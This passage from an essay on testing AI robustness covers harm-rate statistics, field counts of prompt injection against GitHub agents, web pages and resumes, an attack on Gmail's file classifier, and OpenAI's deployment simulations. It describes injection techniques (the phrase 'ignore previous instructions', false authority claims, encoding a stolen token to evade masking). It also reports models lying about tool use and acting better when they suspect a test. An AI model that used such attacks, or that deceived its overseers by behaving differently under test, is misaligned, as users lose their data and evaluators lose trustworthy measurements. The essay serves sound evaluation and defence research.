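| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.375 bits (a factor of about 1.3) |

The last column compares the two chances in each row. Someone who initially thought rates of 1% and 0.5% were equally likely should put the chance of the higher rate at about 7% after a clean result. If the two rates were instead 0.1% and 0.05%, that chance would fall only from 50% to 44%. In both cases, the clean result supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below 0.57%.

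Ranking two models takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. If two models have true harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% and each is tested on 520 prompts, there is a 46% chance that neither produces a harmful response and they tie. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, Kaur puts the chance of detecting the difference with the same number of prompts at 22.6%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

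These figures assume independent prompts, but developers often write prompts as variations on a few templates. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family (those sharing a template) and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. With families of 25 and the same correlation, they carry about as much as 153.

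Drawing several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 listed harmful results for four of 328 prompts, but the testers had drawn five responses to each. The report did not state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

Attempts are least independent when the attacker learns from each one. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. That trial can still be very informative. If such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Those two percentages are hard to determine, and Kaur's are only illustrative.

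### Training the same model again

Testing a model on more prompts measures that model more precisely, but it cannot show whether another model trained in the same way would get the same result. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models that other researchers had trained, three with different random choices on each of 25 collections of text. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, changing only the order of the training examples, and drew 20 responses from each of the resulting 150 models to 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

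When two text collections were compared by the safety of one model trained on each, 23.4% of comparisons ranked them in the opposite order from the averages of all six models per collection. A single model typically differed from its collection's average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the averages differed from each other. Training three models per collection reduced the error to 2.0 points.

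Rankings of attacks changed too. When one jailbreak template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the ranking reversed 25% of the time on a model from a new training run on the same text. It reversed 2% of the time when the models differed only in the order of their safety training. The researchers tested each template on only 5 to 24 prompts, but that source of error affects both figures, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

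Reusing the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, does not solve the problem. Chang and colleagues retrained one model twice with its original seed. The new versions differed from the original in which prompts they were vulnerable to, almost as often as models trained with other seeds did. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations may be enough to change the result of training.

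All these models are small, with at most a billion parameters, and the main judge counted many refusals as successful attacks. But seeds also matter in other experiments. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning a small Llama model on the same data with the same settings gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. However, *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that the order of systems stayed the same between seeds even though attack success rates mostly varied by up to 20 points. That experiment used only ten prompts.

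How much variation between training runs matters depends on what the ranking is for. A company that will use the exact model it tested can ignore this variation until its supplier replaces the model with a retrained version under the same name. A researcher who claims that one training method produces more robust models than another needs to test several models trained with each method.

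## What is known of attacks on deployed systems

An audit can reveal that researchers favoured their own defence in a comparison, but even a fair comparison is of little use to a buyer if the simulated attacks don't resemble real ones. Evidence about real attacks comes from company records, surveys and, more recently, large searches of public text. It is best on how often attacks occur and weaker on how strong they are, and it includes almost nothing on how much their effects vary.

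### Attackers who guess

Many simulated attacks use gradients to find the small change to an input that would most increase a model's error. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether criminals do the same. They found no incident involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They then examined three cases from industry.

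One deployed system that researchers have studied is a security company's detector for phishing websites. In July 2022, it could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. However, a successful gradient attack could have made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, and experts would not have checked that page. The sample is therefore weak evidence that attackers use only simple tricks, although it is good evidence that such tricks work.

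Facebook's spam defences have several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on sending many queries, and few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the verdict takes time and depends on several layers, a spammer cannot easily tell which part of a message led to it. An experiment that lets an attacker send thousands of queries to the last model alone and get instant answers gives that attacker opportunities that most spammers lack.

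The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the team in third place used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners may have saved queries by taking more time, or they may have started late. Apruzzese and colleagues found that research papers rarely account for the time or money an attack takes. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

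In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the researchers admit that they cannot prove the claim in their title. They repeat that there is no concrete evidence of intruders using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors, citing earlier work led by Apruzzese, but report no new search.

### What outsiders can reach

Attackers can follow a model's gradients directly only if they have a copy of the model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, conducted between April and July 2023, of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both obtain the model and choose its inputs, while 34.6% said that outsiders had the access needed for attacks that do not require a copy. This limited access to models may partly explain the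 lack of known gradient attacks.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could send. This table compares the answers with the number of queries needed by 11 published attacks that work without a copy of the model:

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
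| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – |
| No answer | 19% | – |

Few companies set their query limit at the number most of the attacks need, but an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About a quarter of practitioners allowed at least 1,000 queries.

The mismatch is more serious for poisoned training data. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the data, and the other three assumed more. Only 6.6% of practitioners said that outsiders could access their training data, though others collected data from public sources that an attacker might alter first. Companies tended to take either a large part of their data from such sources or none. (Experts' estimates for federated learning were far lower still, at 0.1% of participants or less.)

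Grosse and colleagues measured what attackers could do rather than which attacks had occurred. Their sample skews towards Europe and North America, and they did not invite people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Their study therefore provides little evidence about the AI agents that many companies have since adopted.

### Counts of planted text

Companies now use language models to read web pages, job applications and bug reports, where attackers can plant text. Much of this text is public, so researchers can count it.

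*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. Many projects there use AI agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes (pull requests). Anyone can submit either one, and can include text that the website does not display but an agent receives. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of an October 2025 snapshot of the public web for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden text in resumes collected by the recruiting software company hireEZ.

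| Where | What they counted | Found | Searched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub bug reports, pull requests and comments, 2025–2026 | Hidden attacks on AI agents | 43 | 142.7 million | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Introductory pages of popular GitHub projects, 2026 | Hidden attacks on AI agents | 4 | 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Web pages, 2025 | Instructions to AI systems, for any purpose | 9,676 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 124,000 |
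| Resumes, 2019–2025 | Hidden text meant to influence screening | 2,030 | 196,682 | 1 in 97 |

The highest share is about 34,000 times the lowest, partly because the studies counted different things. More than 90% of the manipulated resumes contained no instructions, only hidden keywords such as extra skills. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before companies commonly screened resumes with language models. About one in 1,400 resumes contained hidden instructions. On the web, many of the instructions were defensive, such as telling AI systems not to copy personal information.

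The share of items that are attacks can also be far from the platform average for a single operator. Four of the 43 GitHub attacks were aimed at gemini-cli, a Google project. GitHub numbers a project's bug reports and pull requests in one sequence, and the numbers rose by about 7,300 between the first of these attacks and the fourth. The three later attacks therefore make up about one in 2,400 items, more than a thousand times the GitHub average. Attackers had singled this project out, so most others will see a much lower share.

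Such differences can change which detector is the better buy. In the earlier example, detector A caught more attacks than detector B but wrongly flagged ten times as many clean inputs. If 1% of inputs are attacks, as with the resumes, A is the better choice when a missed attack does more than about 30 times as much harm as a false alarm. That threshold rises to about 730 times at gemini-cli's share of attacks, and to about a million times at GitHub's average share.

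The counts show no common trend. The share of manipulated resumes in the longer of the two hireEZ datasets was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. On GitHub, Nakibly and Babo found 15 attacks in June 2026, then 5, 8 and 4 in the next three months, but a single account had posted 11 of the June attacks on one day. Google scanned the public web and reported in April 2026 that malicious instructions had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

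None of these studies counted jailbreaks that people type into chatbots. Counting them would require access to private conversations, which usually only the companies running the chatbots have.

### How strong and how varied the attacks are

Most planted instructions on the web are crude. Khodayari and colleagues added cases from two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387, and found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common template is a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Only 13 cases were attempts to extract secrets. Google likewise found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts at self-promotion, and little sign of the data-theft methods security researchers published in 2025.

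The attacks on GitHub were fewer but more deliberate. In 24 of the 43, the hidden text addressed a particular agent that the project used, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's configuration. One attack on gemini-cli told the agent to copy an access token and encode it, which defeats GitHub's automatic masking of secrets. Attackers tried to steal secrets in 19 of the 43 attacks, to make the agent do something else for them in 16, and to change its verdict on a submission in eight.

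Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks against five models, using simulated tools so that no harm could result. Four of the models never complied. The smallest, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with four of the eight attacks on verdicts, four of the 19 on secrets and none of the other 16. This is about as close as the field data come to measuring attack variance, but each model answered each attack only once, so we can't tell how much of the difference between attacks was due to chance.

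Claude Opus 5.5 appeared robust partly because it returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, which stops the attack but leaves the bug report unsorted. It also returned no answer in six runs after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions from the web on 13 models, which had to summarise each page after receiving it in one of four formats. The instructions worked in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, since this format removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Models that received the full code of the page and the server's response rarely followed the instructions, but about a quarter of those runs produced an error, usually because the input was too long.

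A simulation that copied these attacks exactly would be realistic but distinguish between very few systems. Four of the five models in the GitHub replay tied at zero, the same ceiling effect that weak attacks cause in image experiments.

Real attacks can also differ from simulated ones in kind. Zhang and colleagues tested three existing detectors on 10,000 resumes, of which 100 were manipulated. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, but it flagged more than 9,000 of the 10,000 resumes. PromptGuard caught five and PromptArmor caught seven. Both look for explicit instructions, and most applicants only hide keywords. Making the simulated instructions more persuasive would not have revealed this weakness.

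### Researchers attack Gmail

Some researchers attack real products, which shows what a capable attacker could do even if no criminal has tried it. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Gmail with Google's permission. Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify each file's type and send it to the right scanner. Google had published the same version of Magika that Gmail used, so an attacker could compute its gradients on their own computer without querying Gmail.

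The researchers looked for bytes they could change without breaking a file, such as those in comments. By changing 13 bytes, they could make Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats.

Getting malware through Gmail was harder than evading Magika alone. The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect. They removed ".pdf" from its name because Gmail seemed to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output. They also altered the file so that older tools would misidentify its type. Gmail then delivered it to another of their accounts, and it still opened as a PDF on a Linux computer. They demonstrated this only once, so the 90% success rate applies to Magika, not to Gmail.

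Google has since deployed a defended version of Magika. The researchers estimate that a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes would fool it 20% of the time. Retraining Magika and keeping the new version secret would have helped less. An attacker who trained one substitute model and changed 10 bytes still fooled the retrained version 35% of the time, and training more substitutes raised the rate.

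Nasr and colleagues use the number of changed bytes to compare defences, but doubt that it limits real attackers. Nobody reads the bytes of an attachment, and malware with 1,000 altered bytes can work just as well. The 20% figure is therefore not an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. The researchers agree that criminals rarely use gradients, because easier methods usually exist. They consider Gmail an exception, because changing a few bytes was easier than disguising what the malware does.

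### What the records leave out

Records of attacks contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose spammers send 800 crude messages and 200 clever ones, and a company later identifies 90% of the crude ones but only 10% of the clever ones. Its records will contain 720 crude messages and 20 clever ones, so clever attacks will seem to make up less than 3% of the total instead of 20%. A simulation based on those records would be too easy, and could favour a filter that stops only crude attacks.

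The counts of planted text have similar gaps. The GitHub search covered only text hidden from human readers. The web search could miss instructions in other languages or unfamiliar wording, and pages that show instructions only to AI agents. Zhang and colleagues describe their 1% as a lower bound, but about 14% of the resumes they flagged were probably false alarms, which would reduce the figure to 0.9%. They found no manipulation in 100 resumes that their detectors had passed, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to 3% among such resumes, so the true share could be about 4%.

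Careless counting can also exaggerate the danger. In the GitHub study, automatic classifiers labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 32 of them. The reviewers found 11 more attacks among items with other labels, which brought the total to 43. The classifiers' count was about 24 times that total.

Defences can also change which attacks occur. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the share of manipulated resumes fell after 2024 because applicants feared getting caught. Applicants may instead have switched to tricks that the detectors miss, which would produce the same decline in the data. If deterrence is the reason, a company that removed its detector because attacks had become rare might see them return.

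Selective publication introduces another bias. Companies hold the best records but may have reasons to keep successful attacks quiet, while security companies have a commercial interest in showing that threats are real. Nakibly and Babo work for the security company Radware, and hireEZ uses the resume detectors in its own products. These interests don't make their results wrong. Nakibly and Babo released every finding with the reason for its label, so others can check their count, unlike Google's 32%.

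Researchers may have carried out some of the recorded attacks. Six of the 43 GitHub attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack worked. Nakibly and Babo counted them anyway, because criminals can use the same services and the victim can't tell the difference.

Finally, attackers adapt to defences. One person on GitHub filed the same malicious request twice, disguising the characters the second time to get past filters. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes planted instructions as an evolving threat that a company cannot solve once and then forget. Records of past attacks show how attackers behaved against the defences in place at the time, and a new filter gives them a reason to change their methods.

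### Realistic attackers or the worst case

Researchers disagree about whether simulations should copy the attackers people have observed or assume the most capable attacker the threat model allows.

The argument for copying observed attackers is mainly economic. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that defenders have limited budgets and should deal with the most likely threats first. A defence that stops only poorly informed attackers is still valuable, because most attackers are poorly informed. Defending against unlikely attacks can also harm ordinary users. PIGuard, the filter that did best against adaptive attacks in an earlier experiment, roughly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. A company that faces only crude attacks might be better off with a weaker filter. People who prepare for dramatic attacks can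 also miss mundane, everyday ones, as the resume detectors show.

Supporters of worst-case testing reply that attackers use crude methods only as long as those methods work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, and defeated seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Once a skilled person has turned a method into software, unskilled people can use it. Google expects planted instructions to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI to cut their costs. The weakness in Magika could be identified without observing a criminal attack on it.

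Much of the disagreement is about how much harm one successful attack can do. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless, because a single success can expose private data. An attacker who keeps trying will probably get past such a filter eventually, which is disastrous if the attack exposes a company's customer records. But the same filter is excellent if each successful attack only delivers one unwanted advertisement.

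Worst-case testing still requires observing real attacks, because the worst case depends on what the threat model allows. A test that finds the most harmful instruction an applicant could hide in a resume will still miss hidden keywords if its designers never thought of them. Field data can show which kinds of attack the threat model should include, even when they poorly predict how skilled future attackers will be.

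Realistic simulations are better for predicting losses over a short period. A messaging company that retrains its spam filter every month can test candidate filters on recently recorded attacks, weighted by how often each kind occurs, and repeat the test as spammers change their methods. Worst-case simulations are better for testing a claim that a system is secure, or for making decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. The same company should run worst-case simulations before it lets an AI agent read strangers' messages and access customers' accounts.

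## Tests of whether simulations predict reality

Researchers can sometimes check the predictions of both realistic and worst-case simulations by measuring the same thing outside the simulation. A prediction can match reality in level, in ranking, or in which attacks work. Suppose a simulation predicts that 10% of attacks will get past filter A and 20% past filter B, but the true figures are 30% and 60%. The ranking is right, but the level is wrong by a factor of three. Another simulation might get both figures right using attacks that swap in lookalike letters, when spammers actually got through by rewriting whole sentences. Training a filter on lookalike letters would then help very little.

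### Robust averages and old measurements

In 1970 and 1971, a group of statisticians at Princeton, including Tukey, Huber and Hampel, ran a large simulation to compare methods of averaging and published it in 1972. Huber recalls about 68 methods and about 40 combinations of error distribution and sample size, while Kafadar counts 64 methods. Because the group generated the data, they knew the correct answer and could measure each method's error.

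Computing power limited what the study could simulate. The differences between good methods were smaller than the chance variation in the simulation, so Tukey devised shortcuts to reduce that variation. The shortcuts worked for data made by dividing a value from a bell curve by an independent positive number. If the divisor can be any number between 0 and 1, it is sometimes close to zero, which makes the result enormous. Data of this kind contain extreme values equally often in both directions. In the contamination model's terms, the study varied the spread of the bad values but kept their average shift, δ, at zero, so it could not show how well the methods would work when the errors all go in the same direction.

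The group also disagreed about how extreme the data should be. Huber had to persuade Tukey to include one moderately heavy-tailed distribution, because Tukey thought it was too close to the bell curve to be worth testing. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that the same distribution was too extreme to be of practical interest.

*Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?* (Stigler, 1977) tested 11 methods on 20 sets of historical measurements instead of artificial data. The measurements came from attempts to determine the sun's parallax (an angle that gives its distance) in 1761, the density of the earth in 1798 and the speed of light around 1880. Stigler treated the modern values as the truth. Dropping a few of the highest and lowest measurements gave slightly better results than the plain mean, but the mean compared well with many of the newer robust methods.

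Hampel (1997), in *Is statistics too difficult?*, calls Stigler's paper misleading because it ignores systematic errors. Stigler did consider bias in the data, and Hampel had designed some of the robust methods in the Princeton study, so neither account should settle the matter. If an instrument reads too high, every method of averaging its readings will give a result that is too high. In clean batches of 100, the mean had a mean squared error of 0.010 and the median 0.016. If the instrument is off by half the standard deviation of a single measurement, the squared bias adds 0.25 to both, giving 0.260 and 0.266, and the median's disadvantage shrinks from 57% to about 2%. Stray values can even make the less robust method look better, because a few measurements that are far too low pull the mean back towards the true value but hardly move the median.

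Systematic errors therefore make Stigler's test weak, but they don't show that the robust methods would have won a better test. Spjøtvoll and Aastveit (1983), in *Robust Estimators on Laboratory Measurements of Fat and Protein in Milk*, found evidence that robust methods can win. They compared 57 methods in a simulation based on routine measurements of milk from six Norwegian dairies, and the better robust methods were considerably more precise than the mean. Because the study compared precision, an error shared by all the measurements would not have affected its ranking.

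The two results are compatible if the data contained different amounts of error. Gross errors are common in routine data, as Hampel found, but physicists trying to determine a constant probably took more care than a dairy laboratory. A simulation that includes many gross errors could then give the right ranking for the milk data and the wrong one for the speed-of-light data.

Hampel also argues that comparisons are more reliable than absolute measurements. Errors in a series of measurements tend to be correlated because conditions drift. In one series of 135 chemical measurements, the variance of the mean was about 20 times what the usual formula for independent errors gives, so the series was only as informative as about seven independent measurements. If researchers mix the conditions well, much of this drift cancels out when they subtract one result from another. Likewise, a company that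 runs two spam filters on the same messages can learn which is better, even if those messages are too unusual to show how much spam either filter will miss next year.

### Synthetic network traffic

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. These systems watch network traffic for signs of a break-in. The evaluators described their test data as containing "realistic background traffic and many examples of realistic attacks" (Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*).

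In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh questioned whether anyone could verify this. McHugh called the evaluation a monumental undertaking but argued that some of its methods were questionable and may have biased the results. The evaluators had also published relatively little about how they validated their test data.

Unrealistic background traffic can distort a ranking even if every simulated attack faithfully copies a real one. A detector that flags anything unusual will do well on artificial traffic, where hardly anything harmless looks unusual. On a real network, faulty software and odd but innocent requests might trigger so many false alarms that nobody reads them. Rankings can also be distorted if the software that generates the attacks accidentally gives every attack packet a setting that ordinary packets lack. A detector can then rank first by recognising that setting but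 detect no attacks on a real network.

### A simulated security analyst

Many companies use language models to help read network logs. Attackers write part of these logs, because a log records details such as the web address requested or the username tried. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) hid instructions in these fields, then compared a simulated analyst with a real language model, OpenAI's small and now old GPT-4o-mini.

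Pandey and Bhujang used four kinds of attack: a direct command to ignore previous instructions, a false claim of authority (such as a note from the "SOC admin", the head of the security team), fake formatting that makes the log seem to end with a harmless verdict, and instructions disguised as encoded data. The simulated analyst had one of three tasks (labelling each log entry, summarising it or recommending a response) and one of four levels of protection, which made 48 conditions with 120 malicious entries each. The analyst was a simple program that imitated a model's decisions and was calibrated to published research on such attacks.

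This table shows how well the program predicted the real model's attack success rates. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the average error from always predicting a success rate of zero.

| Task | Correlation with the real model | Average error of the program | Average error of always predicting 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 0.22 | 30 points | 13 points |
| Summarising | 0.42 | 27 points | 26 points |
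| Recommending a response | 0.47 | 22 points | 13 points |

The program's predictions are further from the true levels on all three tasks than if it had always predicted zero, which would be useless for finding weaknesses. The correlations are also weak, and because each is based on only 16 conditions, even a correlation of 0.47 could be due to chance.

The program was also wrong about which attacks work. It predicted that direct commands would make an unprotected analyst label 92% of malicious entries as harmless, but the real model never did so in 120 attempts. On the other two tasks, direct commands succeeded at most 15% of the time. Earlier research had found them very effective, but developers have since had years to train models to resist this well-known trick. False claims of authority fooled the unprotected model on 68% of the entries it labelled. A company that set its priorities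 by the simulation would have worked hard to block direct commands, which rarely succeeded here.

The simulation predicted that fake formatting would succeed 95% of the time against an unprotected analyst writing summaries, and the actual rate was 96%. But it underestimated how often the attack would succeed against a protected analyst, where the actual rates were 75% with the simplest protection and 38% with the strictest. Someone who had checked only the unprotected case would have trusted the simulation far too much.

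Pandey and Bhujang conclude that such simulations can suggest hypotheses but cannot show that a model is robust. Their test on a real model is also limited because it used artificial logs. Real logs cut off long fields and have other quirks that could make the attacks more or less successful.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, makes a more direct comparison using ChatGPT conversations. Before a new model is released, the researchers estimate how often it will misbehave. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about having used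 a tool. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although it had updated its software after the model's release. It made the other predictions in retrospect. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a prediction off by that factor would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

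On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and a prediction can get those large differences right while ranking the models wrongly. Here is an invented example, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Model A, predicted | Model A, real | Model B, predicted | Model B, real |
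|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Uncommon | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rare | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every prediction is within a factor of two and the correlation is 0.93, but the safer model is wrong in every row.

Williams and colleagues also tried to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. They got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13, about as good as chance. Its prompts are deliberately difficult, so it may still be a good test of how a model copes with difficult prompts, but this result shows that a harder test can be a poor guide to ordinary use.

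For GPT-5.4, it was harder to beat the much simpler prediction that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation came closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall by the researchers' main measure. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those categories are the most important to predict, but nobody can identify them until after the release.

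The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed it.

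Simulating tools is a more lasting difficulty. An AI agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times during one task, and testers can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the model simulating the responses could consult the original session, the code and records of past responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions.

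None of these comparisons would reveal a weakness in the grading, because the same model grades both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses some kind of misbehaviour, both rates will be too low but will still match.

### Why ordinary conversations reveal little about attacks

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A random sample of a million items would also most likely contain no hidden attacks on AI agents if they were as rare as on GitHub, where one item in 3.3 million contained one.

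A larger sample of conversations would help estimate how often rare accidents happen, but it would help much less with attacks. The rate of an accident in past conversations is a reasonable estimate of its rate in future ones. An attacker who discovers a phrase that makes the model fail can send it a thousand times the next day, so the failure rate depends on what the attacker decides to do. One model could fail less often than another in ordinary use and still be easier to attack.

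The attacks in old conversations were also aimed at the old model. Someone attacking the new one would read its replies and adapt, whereas the simulation normally produces a single reply and stops. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several replies in a row, but that result concerns their estimates for ordinary conversations. The sample also leaves out business customers and programmers who connect their own software to the model, and all conversations with attached files. An attacker might well prefer one of these routes.

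Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is of a risky kind, and a model fails in 20 of 100,000 such conversations, or one in 5,000. These failures then occur once per five million conversations overall, so an ordinary sample would have to be enormous to measure their rate. But oversampling covers only the kinds of risk that already appear in the old conversations, and OpenAI presents the whole method as a supplement to deliberate attack tests.

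### Repeating the test with public data

Outside researchers cannot see private ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether those researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the resulting misalignment rates with the real rates on ChatGPT.

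The predicted rates were off by a factor of about three on average, which is accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, and their correlation with the real rates was 0.65. For six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The public conversations are mostly short chats, which offer few opportunities for this kind of misbehaviour.

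Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models separately for each kind of misbehaviour. The average rank correlation between the predicted and real orders was 0.57. Swapping the first and third of five models in an otherwise correct order would give 0.6. A correlation of 0.57 is clearly better than chance, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two similar models. In a related test with three models, Williams and colleagues used the public data to predict which of two models was better and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

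Another comparison found much stronger agreement. Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 of the public conversations to rank 15 models from four companies and compared that ranking with results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

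However, this compares one simulation with another, and neither measures real high-stakes behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both methods may mostly reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up or follows instructions badly. A model that does better on these everyday problems would then score better on both tests, whether or not it is safer when the stakes are high. The 11 models also differ more from one another than five models from one company do, which makes them easier to rank.

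### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a spam filter, a language model may detect that a simulated attack is a test and behave better than it would with a real user.

In 2026, Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of standard tests as tests. It also classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests. The errors on real conversations often occurred because students had asked for homework help or users were trying out the model. GPT-5.2 seems to have recognised the standard tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

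Because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour. Such remarks appeared in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and 1.2% of runs in tests for cheating, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. According to a grader model, the remarks also influenced the model's decisions more often in the tests than in the replayed conversations.

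Recognising a test can reverse a ranking if it changes one model's behaviour more than another's. A model's overall failure rate is a weighted average of its rates when it does and does not suspect a test. Suppose model A fails 10% of the time whether or not it suspects a test, while model B fails 2% of the time when it suspects one and 20% of the time otherwise. If B suspects a test in 90% of test cases, its measured failure rate is 3.8%, and it looks much safer than A. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, its actual failure rate is 19.1%, almost twice A's. Adding more test prompts of the same kind would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

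The size of this effect in real models is less clear. Williams and colleagues showed that GPT-5.2 can nearly always tell standard tests from real use, but they did not measure how much more often it would have failed the tests if it could not tell the difference. Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues that reveal a test. Researchers who test attacks could insert them into replayed conversations, although a model might still recognize a clumsy attack as a test.

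## Comparing systems when the right settings are unknown

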